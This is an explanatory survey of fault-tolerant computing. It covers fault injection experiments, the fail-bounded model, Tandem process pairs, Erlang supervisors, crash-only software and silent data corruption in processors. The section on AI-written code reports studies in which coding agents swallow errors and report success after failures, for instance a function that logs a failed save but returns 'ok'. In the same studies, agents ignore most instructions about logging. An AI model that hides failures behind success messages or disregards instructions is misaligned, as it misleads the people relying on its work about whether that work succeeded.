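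Killing machines on suspicion destroys work on healthy ones, so Leners and colleagues tried to reduce the guesswork. Their system, Falcon, puts small monitors inside the application, the operating system, the software that runs virtual machines, and the network switch, where they can use local evidence. For instance, a crashed program disappears from the operating system's list of processes, and a program whose main loop has not run for a second is probably stuck. Each monitor also watches the one in the layer above, and if the evidence is inconclusive, it kills only the layer in doubt.

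Falcon detected a range of crashes in under a second. Adding it to ZooKeeper, a widely used coordination service, shortened outages after some crashes by a factor of about six. Falcon still keeps a long timeout for crashes that its monitors miss. If the network splits, it waits, because it can neither inspect nor kill a machine it can't reach. It handles only crashes, so it would treat a program that responds promptly with wrong balances as healthy.

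### Causing faults on purpose

Engineers use fault injection to find out how often a computer actually halts on error. They expose it to radiation, force the wrong voltage onto the pins of its chips, or use software to flip bits in its memory. They then record whether it gave correct output, gave wrong output, or halted.

Arlat, Costes and colleagues (1993), in *Fault Injection and Dependability Evaluation of Fault-Tolerant Systems*, tested Delta-4's small network controller, which its designers had assumed would fail only by crashing. They ran almost 20,000 experiments of about five minutes each on a network of four computers. In each, they forced up to three pins on a chip in one computer's controller to 0 or 1 and observed whether the other three computers kept communicating correctly.

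With a controller that had limited self-checks, the network tolerated 85% of the faults. The team used these experiments to debug the communication software, and a later version raised this to 90%. A controller with duplicated hardware raised it to 99.55%, leaving 18 untolerated faults out of 4,019 that had caused an error. In those 18 cases, healthy computers dropped off the network too. Even 99.55% is below the 99.94% that a two-unit design needs in Powell's example, though tolerating a fault is not quite the same as crashing cleanly.

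A group centred on the University of Coimbra in Portugal spent years studying whether a single computer could do as well without a duplicate. In *Experimental evaluation of the fail-silent behavior in computers without error masking*, Madeira and Silva (1994) injected about 20,000 faults at the pins of two systems. With no error detection, up to 46% of the faults led to output that a fail-silent computer would not have produced. Simple detectors that look for abnormal behaviour, such as a program accessing memory it has no right to use, cut this to between 0.4% and 2.3%. The figures depended heavily on the system, the program and the type of fault, so they cannot be applied to other machines.

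Rela, Madeira and Silva (1996) report in *Experimental evaluation of the fail-silent behaviour in programs with consistency checks* that other experiments with such simple detectors had found rates above 10%. Most of the undetected errors were wrong data in a program that otherwise behaved normally. Rela and colleagues added assertions, conditions that a correct result must meet, such as a temperature lying within a plausible range. These stopped about 40% of the remaining violations. They then tried the stronger matrix checksums and found that most of the errors still undetected came from the processor jumping a short distance to the wrong instruction. After they added a simple software check on the order in which the program's steps ran, the computer was fail-silent for about 98% of all injected faults, with no special hardware.

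Prata and colleagues tracked down the rest. Their program read two 200 by 200 matrices from a file, multiplied them and wrote the result to another file. During each run they flipped one random bit at a random moment in a random part of the machine, such as the arithmetic unit, a register or main memory. They compared three versions of the program.

| Outcome | No checks (2,809 faults) | Matrix checksums (8,645 faults) | Protected checksums (9,768 faults) |
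|---|---|---|---|
| Correct output | 45.7% | 43% | 45.6% |
| No output: crash | 2.3% | 1.9% | 2.4% |
| No output: error detected | 21.5% | 51.7% | 50.5% |
| Wrong output within the tolerance | 4.6% | 1.6% | 1.5% |
| Wrong output beyond the tolerance | 25.9% | 1.8% | 0% |

The 1.8% in the middle column came mainly from two weaknesses. Some faults damaged the data before the program computed the checksums or after it verified them. Others made the processor skip the check and go straight to the instruction that writes the file.

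The third version closes both gaps. Whoever creates the input file adds an ordinary checksum, and the program verifies it only after computing the matrix checksums, so the data is always protected. The output file gets an ordinary checksum in the same way. The program also runs the final check twice and adds a different secret number to a running total after each success. It writes the total to the file next to the result, and whoever reads the file rejects it if the total is wrong. A processor that jumps past the checks will almost certainly write the wrong total.

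These percentages include faults that changed nothing. Powell's coverage p concerns only units that fail, so the harmless faults should be excluded when estimating it. Excluding them raises the 1.8% to 3.2%.

### Wrong, but within limits

Even the third version was not fail-silent. In 148 runs, it wrote a matrix that was wrong by less than the tolerance and raised no alarm. That is 2.8% of the 5,314 faults that had any effect, so its coverage as a fail-silent program is only about 97%. Still, calling it Byzantine would be an exaggeration, because even its worst errors were smaller than the tolerance.

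Prata and colleagues propose an intermediate category, fail-bounded. A fail-bounded system gives correct output, stops, or gives wrong output whose error stays within a limit set by its checks. The definition requires that the checks always run and that nothing alters the output afterwards, which is why they took such care over skipped checks. As the limit shrinks to zero, the system becomes fail-silent, and as it grows indefinitely, the output can be arbitrarily wrong.

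The model suits systems that already cope with small errors. A furnace controller repeatedly measures the temperature and adjusts the gas, so it corrects a slightly wrong setting much as it corrects for an open door. Prata and colleagues applied the same protection to a commercial controller for pottery furnaces and injected almost 50,000 faults. They estimated with 99% confidence that the rate of output outside the limits was no more than 0.009%. The protection added about 14% to the running time. They also suggest using the model for traffic lights, where an occasional change in the order of the green phases does no harm as long as two crossing lanes never have green together.

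The usefulness of the fail-bounded model depends on the check. A bank program that only checks that a balance lies between zero and a million dollars is fail-bounded, but it could still show a balance of $10,985.76 to a customer who has $500.00. Prata and colleagues leave open whether designers can build large distributed systems from fail-bounded parts.

### How many faults a claim needs

Observing no misses in 9,768 faults puts an upper limit on the miss rate, which may still be above zero. If the true rate is m, the chance of seeing no misses in n independent trials is (1 − m)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−mn) when m is small. This chance falls to 5% when mn is about 3, so after n trials without a miss, engineers can say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 3/n. For 99% confidence the limit is 4.6/n, which for 9,768 trials gives the 0.05% that Prata and colleagues report.

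To support a coverage of 0.9994, a test has to show that the miss rate is below 0.0006, which takes 3 divided by 0.0006, or 5,000, faults with no misses. At five minutes per fault, as in the Delta-4 tests, that takes about 17 days, compared with 25,000 unit-years of waiting for natural failures. A single miss raises the requirement to about 7,900 faults. The 5,314 effective faults in the protected matrix program are just enough to support 0.9994, but only for that program, and only if errors within the tolerance count as acceptable.

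The percentage can still mislead. Schirmeier, Borchert and Spinczyk demonstrate this in *Avoiding Pitfalls in Fault-Injection Based Comparison of Program Susceptibility to Soft Errors* (2015) with a program that prints "Hi". It runs for eight processor cycles and uses 16 bits of memory, so a flip can happen at 128 combinations of bit and cycle. Of these, 48 spoil the output, which gives a coverage of 62.5%. Adding four do-nothing instructions at the start creates 64 more combinations, all harmless. This raises coverage to 75%, although the same 48 flips still spoil the output.

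The same thing happened with a real test program they had protected with checksums and duplicated data. Its coverage rose from 87% to 99%, but it took 32 times as long to run. That gave stray particles far more time to hit it, and the expected number of failures per run rose more than fivefold. Schirmeier and colleagues therefore want researchers to compare versions of a program by their total number of failures. This objection mostly doesn't apply to the matrix experiments, because the checksums added only about 2% to the running time.

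The 3/n rule also assumes that the injected faults resemble those the machine will meet in service. Arlat and colleagues recommend drawing both the faults and the workload at random from what engineers expect in operation, but engineers often don't know what to expect. Many studies inject faults by flipping a single bit. In *An Empirical Study of the Impact of Single and Multiple Bit-Flip Errors*, Sangchoolie, Pattabiraman and Karlsson (2021) point out that as chips shrink and run at lower voltages, one particle is more likely to corrupt several bits at once, so single-bit tests may be unrealistic.

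Machines with real defects can be even harder to catch. Khosla cites a 2025 study in which Ma and colleagues ran matrix checksums on 15 production machines known to compute wrong results. The checksums missed the corruption on 14 of them because most of the errors were small enough to be mistaken for rounding error.

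## Writing programs that fail fast

Duplicate processors can't catch a programming mistake, because both run the same faulty program and produce the same wrong answer. The program needs its own checks, and something to take over when a check stops it.

### What stopped Tandem's computers

Tandem built computers with duplicated hardware for customers who needed to avoid outages. Gray, who worked there, analysed seven months of failure reports from more than 2,000 Tandem systems. Customers reported 166 failures, or one per system every 7.8 years. Gray believed they reported only about half, which would make the rate one every 3.8 years. Conventional systems at the time failed every week or two.

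About a third of the failures came from new products with recurring problems. Gray set these aside, along with failures of discs that had no duplicate, and sorted the remaining 107 by cause. System administration, which includes operators' mistakes, configuration and maintenance, caused 42%, and software caused 25%. Hardware and the environment (power cuts, lost telephone lines, a fire and a flood) caused the rest. Gray estimated that the machines had about 50,000 hardware faults in that time, fewer than one in a thousand of which interrupted service.

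Software stopped a given Tandem system only about once in 50 years. Tandem supplied about 4 million lines of code, and Gray guessed that one bug per thousand lines survived testing, or several thousand bugs in total. He thought the systems tolerated most of these bugs because their design combined fail-fast modules with backups and transactions.

### Process pairs and transactions

Tandem divided its software into processes, running programs that each had their own memory and communicated only by sending messages. A faulty process therefore couldn't overwrite another's data. Each process was fail-fast, meaning it routinely checked its inputs, intermediate results, outputs and data structures, and stopped if it found an error.

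Stopping protects the data but interrupts the service, so each important process has a backup on another processor. Gray calls the two a process pair and describes five ways to build one:

| Design | How the backup keeps up | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Lockstep | It executes the same instructions at the same time | It hits every bug at the same moment |
| State checkpointing | The primary sends it each change of state before any major event | Hard to program |
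| Automatic checkpointing | The operating system stores the primary's messages and replays them | Seems to send a lot of data |
| Delta checkpointing | The primary sends logical updates instead of copies of its memory | Hard to program |
| Persistence | It knows only which connections are open | It has no record of the work in progress |

Persistence is the simplest design, but on its own it can leave a transfer between two accounts half done. Gray solved this by adding transactions, which are groups of operations that either all take effect or none do. When the primary stops, the database undoes the unfinished transfer and the backup starts it again from the customer's original request. Application programmers could then write ordinary fail-fast code and leave recovery to the system.

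### Do bugs vanish on retry?

A backup that runs the same code is useful only if the bug doesn't recur. Gray conjectured that it usually won't. Testing removes the bugs that appear every time, so the ones left in mature software depend on rare coincidences, such as a race condition or a device that fails at the wrong moment. Gray called these Heisenbugs because they tend to go away when someone looks for them. He called the repeatable kind Bohrbugs, after the solid Bohr model of the atom.

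The evidence came from one experiment, in which Gray read the error logs of the spooler, a program built from fail-fast processes, on several dozen systems. Whenever a process detected a fault and stopped, its partner retried the operation. The retry failed for only one of 132 software faults.

In 2000, researchers at the University of Michigan tested the conjecture on the open-source Apache web server, GNOME desktop and MySQL database. They read 139 reports of serious bugs in released versions, and often the fixes too, to judge whether each bug would make the same request fail again.

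| Program | Fails every time | Depends on a condition that will probably persist | Depends on a passing condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apache | 36 | 7 | 7 |
| GNOME | 39 | 3 | 3 |
| MySQL | 38 | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 113 | 14 | 12 |

Only 12 of the 139 (9%) were likely to disappear on a retry. Many of the others were ordinary mistakes that testing might have caught. One version of Apache crashed whenever it received a very long web address, and MySQL crashed when someone counted the rows of an empty table.

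The gap between 99% and 9% comes partly from what each study counted. Gray counted occurrences in a log, whereas a bug report counts once no matter how often the bug occurs. People also may not bother to report a crash they can't reproduce. Tandem probably also tested its software more thoroughly.

The two studies also covered different kinds of retry. Gray's conjecture was about a program that restarts from a fresh state. The Michigan researchers assumed a recovery system that has no information about the program and so has to restore everything, including leaked memory and files left open by mistake. Their table therefore counts a bug that uses up all the available file handles as persistent, though a fresh start would often clear it.

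In a 1993 field study of Tandem's operating system, Lee and Iyer found that process pairs recovered from 82% of software faults. According to the Michigan researchers, many of these recoveries succeeded because the backup started from a different state or never repeated the failed task, and others involved bugs that affected only the backup. Without those cases, 29% of the faults were transient. But operators mainly care that the service survives, and it usually did. A restart from a clean state is therefore worth trying, even though most reported bugs are repeatable. If the same request fails again, more retries are unlikely to help.

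### One function, written twice

Programmers are often taught to keep a program running by working around errors. Shore, in *Fail Fast*, objects that such software fails "in mysterious ways later on", and recommends that it fail immediately and visibly instead. The difference can come down to a few lines. This Python function looks up a bank balance and swallows any error:

```python
def balance_in_cents(customer):
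    try:
        record = database.read(customer)
        return record["cents"]
    except Exception:
        return 0
```

This version fails fast:

```python
def balance_in_cents(customer):
    try:
        record = database.read(customer)
    except TimeoutError as cause:
        raise BalanceUnavailable(customer) from cause
    cents = record["cents"]
    if not isinstance(cents, int):
        raise CorruptRecord(customer, cents)
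    return cents
```

Suppose a monthly program calls this function and charges $5 to every account that holds less than $100. One customer has $500, but the database times out when the program tries to read their record.

The first version of the function discards the timeout and returns 0. The calling program receives a number below 10,000 cents, charges the customer $5 and moves on to the next account. The log contains no error. No caller could detect the failure, because 0 is also the correct result for an empty account.

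In the second version, the function raises an exception. The calling program does not handle it, so the program stops without charging this customer. The log shows the customer's number and, because of `from cause`, the original timeout. Someone can then restart the program. If it records each fee and the month in a single transaction, it can skip the customers it has already charged.

The first version also hides bugs. If the programmer types "cent" instead of "cents", the lookup fails for every customer, and the function reports that they all have nothing. In the second version, the same typo stops the program the first time anyone runs it.

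### What to check and what to report

The second version treats a timeout differently from a corrupt record. A timeout can happen in a correct program, but a balance that isn't a whole number should never occur, so it points to a bug or damaged data. Many languages have a statement, the assertion, to catch conditions that should never occur. The computer scientist Regehr uses a definition in which an assertion is a condition that is true unless the program has a bug. By that definition, a programmer shouldn't assert that a file will open, because the file may be missing even if the program has no bug.

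Armstrong (2003), a thesis on Erlang, a programming language developed for telephone switches, similarly distinguishes exceptions from errors. An exception occurs when the system running the program has no defined action to take. It counts as an error only if the programmer doesn't know what to do either. Armstrong's example is a function that translates instructions into numbers. The specification gives 1 for "load" and 2 for "store", and doesn't mention "jump". Armstrong's rule is to raise an exception whenever the specification doesn't cover a case, so the function should raise one for "jump" rather than return a plausible number. He complains that many programmers engage in "creative guess-work" instead.

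Gray recommended defensive programming, by which he meant checking everything and stopping at the first error. One of Erlang's slogans is "Do not program defensively", but this differs from Gray's advice mostly in terminology. Armstrong objects to extra code for cases that nobody specified. An Erlang function that handles only "load" and "store" already fails when it receives "jump", and the automatic error message is often as good as one the programmer would write. In a language without such built-in checks, the programmer has to write them.

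Missing data needs similar care because it is only sometimes an error. An early Erlang library had one function for looking up a word in a dictionary, which returned either the value or "not found". Readers of a program couldn't tell whether its author had expected the word to be there. Armstrong proposes replacing it with "fetch", which raises an exception if the word is missing, and "search", which reports its absence as a normal result. The programmer has to choose between them, and neither returns a made-up value when the word is missing.

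An error message should also contain enough information to find the cause. Armstrong advises programmers to ask what the log will show if the program fails, and to add whatever is missing. Causes are easily lost when an error passes through several programs. In a case Wu describes, a daily digest failed for two days with the message "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway". The free quota at a backup language model provider had run out, and the provider explained this in its reply. One program wrapped the reply in a general 502 error, the next didn't read the body of that error, and the last cut the rest down to a code and a phrase. Each step was reasonable on its own, but the person who received the alert couldn't act on it.

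### Letting another process restart it

Erlang's best-known slogan is "Let it crash". Armstrong separates workers, which do the job, from supervisors, which watch them and restart them. When a worker dies, its supervisor receives a message with the reason. If the workers are independent, the supervisor restarts only the one that died. If they depend on one another, it stops and restarts them all. Supervisors can have their own supervisors, so a failure that one level can't repair passes up to the next. If restarting doesn't work, the system can attempt a simpler task.

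This keeps recovery code out of the worker, which cannot reliably judge its own state after an error. It also handles hardware failures, because a supervisor on another computer receives the same kind of message when a worker's machine fails.

A small server in the thesis illustrates a milder form of the idea. It stores people's locations, and Armstrong planted a bug in the part that looks them up. A request for "robert" triggers the bug. The server logs the error, tells the client that the request crashed, and returns to its earlier state. It then answers the next request, for "joe", correctly.

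*Crash-Only Software* (Candea and Fox, 2003) describes programs that have no ordinary shutdown procedure. A crash-only program stops only by crashing and starts only by running its recovery code. Every program will crash sooner or later, so it needs working recovery code anyway. In most systems that code runs rarely and gets little testing, but in a crash-only system it runs at every start. The mechanism for stopping the program is outside it, for instance a command to the operating system, so it works even if the program's own code is in a bad state.

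Crashing and restarting can also be quicker than a clean restart. In an informal comparison by Candea and Fox, Windows XP took 61 seconds to shut down cleanly and restart, and 48 seconds to come back after a crash. A Linux system took 104 seconds for a clean restart and 75 seconds after a crash. Candea and Fox lost no important data in either experiment.

A crash-only program must keep all its important data in a dedicated store, such as a database, that can survive crashes. Any program that calls a crash-only program must set a time limit on each request and mark whether the request is safe to repeat. "Set the balance to $400" is safe to repeat if nothing else has changed the account, but "subtract $100" is not, unless the request has a number that lets the receiver recognise a duplicate. Candea and Fox accept that some of this slows normal operation, since programs often gain speed by holding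 unsaved data in memory.

Time limits and restarts deal with components that stop or hang. The system still depends on the program's own checks to catch wrong data before it reaches the disk.

### How often a buggy program stops in time

In 1998 the Michigan researchers measured this for Postgres, a large database program with abundant error checking, which they made stricter by halting it at any warning. They ran it on a simulated computer that repeats a run exactly, so they could process the same banking transactions with and without a fault and compare the contents of memory and disk.

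They injected 13 kinds of fault. Some flipped random bits in memory, and some altered single machine instructions. The rest imitated programmers' mistakes, such as forgetting to set a variable, copying too many bytes or writing "less than or equal to" instead of "less than". For each kind they collected 50 runs in which a fault took effect, 650 in all. They usually injected five faults per run to make it more likely that at least one would take effect.

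They counted a run as a violation of the fail-stop model if the final contents of the disk matched no state recorded during the healthy run. A match with an earlier state was acceptable because Postgres then appeared to have stopped cleanly at that point. By this test, Postgres wrote wrong data to disk before halting in 46 runs, or 7%. When the researchers also undid the transactions that were unfinished at the crash, the number fell to 15 runs, or 2%.

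| Kind of fault (50 runs each) | Wrong data on disk | Still wrong after undoing unfinished transactions |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong comparison ("off by one") | 8 | 3 |
| Deleted instruction | 6 | 3 |
| Result stored in the wrong place | 6 | 2 |
| Bit flip in the heap (long-lived memory) | 5 | 0 |
| Copying too many bytes | 4 | 1 |
| Missing lock between simultaneous tasks | 0 | 0 |
| The other seven kinds together | 17 | 6 |

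Transactions can't repair everything, because they undo only what the program has written since the current transaction began. If Postgres commits a transaction that contains wrong data and detects an error only later, the wrong data stays. The timings fit this explanation. The median run continued for 4.3 million instructions after the fault took effect, compared with 13.8 million for runs that left wrong data on disk and 24.5 million for those that transactions failed to repair. A complete run took 57 million instructions.

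The 7% and 2% are shares of all runs, including the 44% in which Postgres carried on to the end. Postgres detected an error and halted in 55%, or about 358 runs. The researchers describe the violations as halts that came too late, so it makes sense to count them as a share of halts. About one halt in eight came too late without transactions, and about one in 24 with them. These figures come from one program with artificial faults, often several at once, so they are at best a rough guide to other software. They suggest that a program with careful checks can still be far from fail-stop, and that transactions bring it much closer.

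### When saved data brings the failure back

Undoing recent work is acceptable for a bank transfer, which can be processed again, but more annoying for someone typing a document. In *Exploring Failure Transparency and the Limits of Generic Recovery*, Lowell, Chandra and Chen (2000) asked whether an operating system could hide crashes from users completely, with no help from the programs. The system would have to save each program's entire state from time to time and restore it after a crash. They found that this approach has two requirements that often conflict.

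One requirement, called Save-work, is that before a program shows the user anything, it must save the result of any unpredictable event that the output depends on. Suppose a program flips a coin, displays "heads" and crashes. If it resumes from a point before the flip, it may display "tails". The user would then have seen both results, which could never happen in a run without a crash.

The other requirement, Lose-work, is that a program must not save its state once it is on course to crash. Suppose a message arrives at an unlucky moment and causes the program to write past the end of a buffer, which overwrites a pointer (the memory address of some other data). Later the program uses the pointer and crashes. If it saved its state after the damage, it will restore the bad pointer and crash again. If it saved after the message but before the damage, the steps that follow are fixed and will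 overwrite the pointer again. The program can avoid the crash only if its last save came before the message, since the message may arrive at a different moment next time.

If the program displays something between the message and the crash, it can't meet both requirements, because it has to save before the display and any save at that point preserves the failure. If a bug appears every time, the program is on course to crash from the moment it starts, so there is never a safe time to save.

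Lowell and colleagues injected faults into Postgres and the text editor nvi, collecting about 50 crashes for each of seven kinds of fault. The program had saved its state after the fault took effect in 37% of the nvi crashes and 33% of the Postgres crashes, leaving about 65% in which it had not. They combined this with the finding that at most 15% of bugs in Apache, GNOME and MySQL are transient. From these figures, they estimated that recovery is possible in at most 65% of 15% of crashes, or about 10%, and that the two requirements conflict in the other 90%.

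The 90% figure is quite uncertain, because it applies the mix of bugs in three programs to two others. It also relies on bug reports, which may leave out crashes that people couldn't reproduce. If half of all crashes came from transient bugs, the same calculation would show that up to a third of all crashes were recoverable. The figure covers only recovery that restores everything and hides the crash from the user, so it doesn't apply to a supervisor that restarts a worker from scratch.

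Bugs in the operating system did less harm, probably because the system often stopped before it had damaged the program's data. After crashes caused by these bugs, recovery failed 15% of the time for nvi and 3% for Postgres.

In 2002 the Michigan researchers compared three ways of saving data for recovery. Each program's own recovery saved selected data at chosen moments. A general system saved everything before each visible output. An intermediate version saved everything, but only as often as the program itself would have. The table covers 400 runs per program in which a fault inside the program caused a crash or a wrong result.

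| Program | Saved corrupted data: own recovery | Saved corrupted data: everything, at the program's own save points | Saved corrupted data: everything, at each output | Finished with a wrong result and no error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nvi (text editor) | 19% | 27% | 41% | 9% |
| Postgres (database) | 1% | 11% | 34% | 6% |
| oleo (spreadsheet) | 1% | 3% | 27% | 22% |

Lowell and colleagues recommend that programs save less data, save it less often, and check their data immediately before each save. The first two measures leave fewer chances to preserve damaged data. They also want programs to fail fast, crashing as soon as possible after a bug takes effect, so that they are less likely to save in between. No method of recovery helps with the runs in the last column, because no check ever triggered it. The researchers attribute the spreadsheet's 22% to sparse error checking.

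### Error handling in AI-written code

Language models now write a good deal of code, and some engineers complain that this code tends to hide errors. *AIRA* (Parris, 2026) gives a typical example of a function that tries to save some data and, if the save fails, writes a warning to the log but still returns the status "ok".

Parris built a scanner that searches code for 15 such patterns, including catch-all error handlers, success messages after a failure and programs that continue after a failed start. He ran it on 955 files attributed to AI and 955 written by people. The AI files averaged 0.435 high-severity findings and the human files 0.242, a ratio of 1.8. The AI files had the higher average in JavaScript, Python and TypeScript. In a smaller pilot with 300 files of each kind, the ratio was 1.32 overall and 3.18 for JavaScript alone.

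The scanner counts suspicious patterns, and nobody checked how many of them led to wrong results. Parris acknowledges that some of the flagged code is intentional. The two sets of files may also differ in ways that have little to do with who wrote them. In the pilot, the human files came from only 21 projects, none with any changes since the end of 2021, while the AI files came from 126 projects. The larger comparison is more convincing because it drew its human files from 279 projects. People swallow errors fairly often too, with about 230 high-severity findings in 955 human-written files.

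Parris suspects that training is responsible. Developers of language models reward answers that human raters like, and raters may rate a program that crashes lower than one that finishes with a wrong result. A model trained this way could learn to suppress errors. This is plausible, but a comparison of finished files can't confirm it, because the kinds of task people give to AI could produce the same difference. A better test would compare the same model's code before and after that stage of training.

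An average for "AI code" may not describe any particular tool well. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) examined changes that five coding agents submitted to real software projects. On several measures of quality and maintenance, the agents differed more from one another than from human programmers.

Telling an agent to follow the rules may not be enough. *Do AI Coding Agents Log Like Humans?* (Ouatiti, Sayagh and colleagues, 2026) examined logging, which helps people find out why a program stopped, in 4,550 sets of changes made by agents in 81 open-source projects. In 58.4% of the projects, agents changed logging code less often than people did, although their code had a higher density of logging when they did change it. Only 4.7% of the changes came with explicit instructions about logging, and the agents failed to follow constructive requests 67% of the time.

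Ouatiti and colleagues suggest that projects may need automatic rules instead of written requests. For error handling, a project could reject any change that catches every exception without raising it again, whoever wrote it. The project would also need a way to approve exemptions for code such as the supervisor in Armstrong's server, which catches every error on purpose.

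## Finding processors that give wrong results without crashing

A program's checks are reliable only if the processor running them computes correctly. Most system software assumes that a processor either computes correctly or stops. *Cores that don't count* (Govindaraju and colleagues, 2021), a paper from Google, calls this assumption a "fiction". Google had found that some cores, the separate computing units on a processor chip, occasionally gave a wrong answer without raising any error. Factory tests had missed these faults.

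### Why a chip is wrong only some of the time

A manufacturing defect or a worn circuit can make the same processor give wrong results repeatedly, whereas a stray particle flips a bit once and leaves the chip healthy. The errors often occur only in a circuit that few instructions use. *Detecting silent data corruptions in the wild* (Dixit, Boyle and colleagues, 2022) describes a processor that calculates 3 × 5 correctly but returns 10 for 3 × 4. The same chip may also get 3 × 5 wrong at a different voltage, clock speed or temperature. Faults can also appear as a chip ages. Engineers at Meta ran one calculation on a device once a day, and the device failed only after six months.

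Meta described its first detailed case in 2021, after rows went missing from a database. A processor had calculated 1.1 to the power of 53 as 0 instead of 156.24. *Understanding Silent Data Corruptions in a Large Production CPU Population* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports that the machine had calculated the size of a file as zero, and that engineers can need months to trace such an error.

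Servers protect their memory with error-correcting codes, which work like parity but use enough extra bits to repair a single flipped bit. These codes don't catch a processor's wrong results, because the computer calculates the extra bits from whatever the processor sends. If the processor sends 0 instead of 156.24, the memory stores the 0 with extra bits that match it.

The usual health monitors also miss these faults. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 23 defective graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing) at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Their memory-error counts, clock speeds, temperatures and status registers looked the same as those of healthy GPUs.

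### How many processors are faulty

Meta and Google published the first figures from large fleets in 2021, but the figures were vague. Meta reported hundreds of faulty processors in hundreds of thousands of machines, and Google a few faulty cores per several thousand machines. Dixit and colleagues put Meta's rate at about one device in a thousand, whereas earlier research on particle strikes had assumed one fault in a million devices. Both companies used private tests, so outsiders couldn't judge how many faulty chips the tests missed.

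Wang and colleagues tested over a million processors in 28 Alibaba Cloud data centres over 32 months. They found 3.61 faulty processors per 10,000, of which 3.26 failed a test before going into service and 0.35 failed a regular test later. The chip manufacturer supplied the 633 test programs and confirmed every faulty processor in the results. Rates for different processor designs ranged from 0.08 to 9.29 per 10,000, and were no lower for newer designs than for older ones.

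The true rate is probably higher, because this figure includes only processors that failed a test. Wang and colleagues knew of faulty processors that the test programs had missed, mostly ones that went wrong when several tasks competed for the same data. Alibaba's services also still had corruption despite the testing. Since all the processors came from one manufacturer, the rate may not apply to other manufacturers' processors.

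More recent estimates are no lower. Meta (2025) still reports about one fault per thousand devices and blames the increasing density of silicon in AI chips. *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Govindaraju and Liu, 2025) estimates that defective chips of every type used in data centres escape factory tests at least ten times as often as industry targets allow.

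The studies differ on when faults appear. At Alibaba, 90% of the faulty processors failed before they went into service. At ByteDance, only 25% of the faulty GPUs failed before service, another 25% failed within two months, and 40% failed after about a year. The GPU vendor's analysis points to wear, in which heavy use gradually changes the electrical resistance of the circuits. But ByteDance's standard tests missed most defective GPUs, so some that failed later may have been faulty from the start. Because faults can develop with use or escape early tests, a company that tests its chips only once will miss some.

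### Testing the machines

Testing starts at the factory, where every extra second per chip slows production. The company that assembles the racks then tests them for a few days to a week, and the data centre runs its own tests for up to a couple of days. Testing used to end there, because engineers expected later faults to show up in the machines' health monitors.

Testing a machine in service takes time away from customers' work. Meta reduces this lost time with a tool called Fleetscanner, which tests machines that are already out of service for an upgrade or repair. Fleetscanner runs calculations with known answers and, according to Meta, covers the whole fleet every 45 to 60 days. A defective machine can therefore corrupt data for weeks before Fleetscanner tests it.

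At Alibaba, a full round of tests took 10.55 hours per processor every three months. That is 0.49% of the processor's time, equivalent to leaving nearly 5,000 processors idle in a fleet of a million. In one group of tens of thousands of processors, 560 of the 633 test programs never detected an error. Wang and colleagues gave more time to the programs that had found faults before, which cut a round to about an hour. On six faulty processors, the shorter round also detected a larger share of the known errors. The shorter round may be worse at detecting new kinds of defect, since it relies on past discoveries.

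Some faults are harder to find because they appear only when a processor is hot. One Alibaba processor failed a particular test only above 59 °C, and several days of testing at lower temperatures found nothing. Another failed a test only if a more demanding test had first heated the chip. Wang and colleagues therefore heat processors before testing them. When a processor in service gets hotter than usual, they briefly slow its work.

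Meta also uses a tool called Ripple to run tests that last only milliseconds alongside live work. Data Center Knowledge reports that these tests found 70% of the corruption in the fleet within 15 days, but that only the longer tests could find the rest. VentureBeat's *How Meta detects and mitigates silent errors* reports that Fleetscanner covered 93% of one family of defects, including 23% that Ripple could not reach. Ripple can slow down the programs it runs alongside, so Meta had to adjust it for each type of work.

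A more basic weakness of short tests is that they can miss errors that only appear after a longer sequence of instructions. In *ITHICA*, Vavelidou, Fuller and colleagues (2026) tested over 3,000 Google servers that were already suspect or confirmed as defective. Their tests caught 100, and only one of these would repeat its error in a test of a single instruction. The others needed longer sequences, in some cases a whole program. Wang and colleagues had found that errors were more likely when a program used a faulty instruction heavily, but Vavelidou and colleagues found that the preceding instructions mattered more.

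Their tool turns an ordinary program into a test by repeating its instructions with the same inputs and comparing the results. Repetition can expose a defective chip because the defects that escape factory tests tend to give inconsistent answers. The researchers demonstrated this on a simulated processor by jamming a signal so that instructions no longer waited for their inputs. When the processor ran the same multiplication twice in a row, the first used a zero because the real number hadn't arrived yet, and the second used the right number. On the real servers, this method found 39% more defective machines than checking only the final output of the same programs. The method can't detect a chip that gives the same wrong answer every time.

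*SiliFuzz* (2021), an earlier Google tool, covers that case by running its tests on many cores and machines and comparing the results. But its tests are short, and the repeated instructions found 69% more defective servers.

### Checking the results

Since no set of tests finds every defective chip, engineers also check the results of live work. With an end-to-end checksum, the program that creates the data computes the checksum, and the program that finally uses the data verifies it. This adds little overhead and detects damage that occurs anywhere between the two programs. It does not detect a result that was already wrong when the first program computed the checksum.

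The checksum can also be wrong. A storage program at Alibaba kept reporting damaged customer data, and after weeks of debugging, engineers found that a faulty processor was miscalculating the checksums. Checksum programs often use vector instructions, which process several numbers at once. Wang and colleagues found that the parts of a processor that run these instructions are among the most prone to errors.

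Plausibility checks catch only large errors. In the 27 faulty processors that Wang and colleagues studied closely, 99.9% of the errors in 64-bit fractional numbers changed the result by less than 0.02%. Errors in 32-bit integers were often larger, with 40% changing the result by more than 100%. The checksums for matrix multiplication also miss small errors.

Pair-and-compare would catch nearly all of this, but Wang and colleagues consider the extra hardware too expensive for all but a few critical applications. Some calculations can be checked without that hardware because a program can reverse them. For example, it can decrypt a file immediately after encrypting it and compare the result with the original.

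Meta's Hardware Sentinel analyses the exceptions that programs raise to look for cores that behave abnormally, without running tests or checking results. Meta reports that it outperforms the test-based methods by 41%. But it works only if the defect sometimes causes an exception, and many defects in AI chips don't cause one in time.

### One faulty chip in a training run

Training a large AI model uses thousands of GPUs, divided into groups that each hold a copy of the model. Each group calculates a gradient, a list of small adjustments to the model's parameters, from its own share of the data. The groups then combine their gradients and apply the result to every copy, so a wrong gradient from one chip changes them all.

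Meta describes two common outcomes when a faulty chip is used in training. The chip may produce a "not a number" value, which spreads through later calculations until the whole cluster halts. Or it may produce a wrong but ordinary-looking number, and then training appears to continue but the model doesn't improve. Engineers can take weeks or months to notice the second outcome.

Zheng and colleagues cite Meta's figures for training on 16,000 GPUs. Hardware failed about every 2.78 hours, and silent data corruption caused about 1.4% of the failures, or roughly one case every eight days. Google reported a case every week or two on its own AI chips. These figures exclude any corruption that engineers never recognised.

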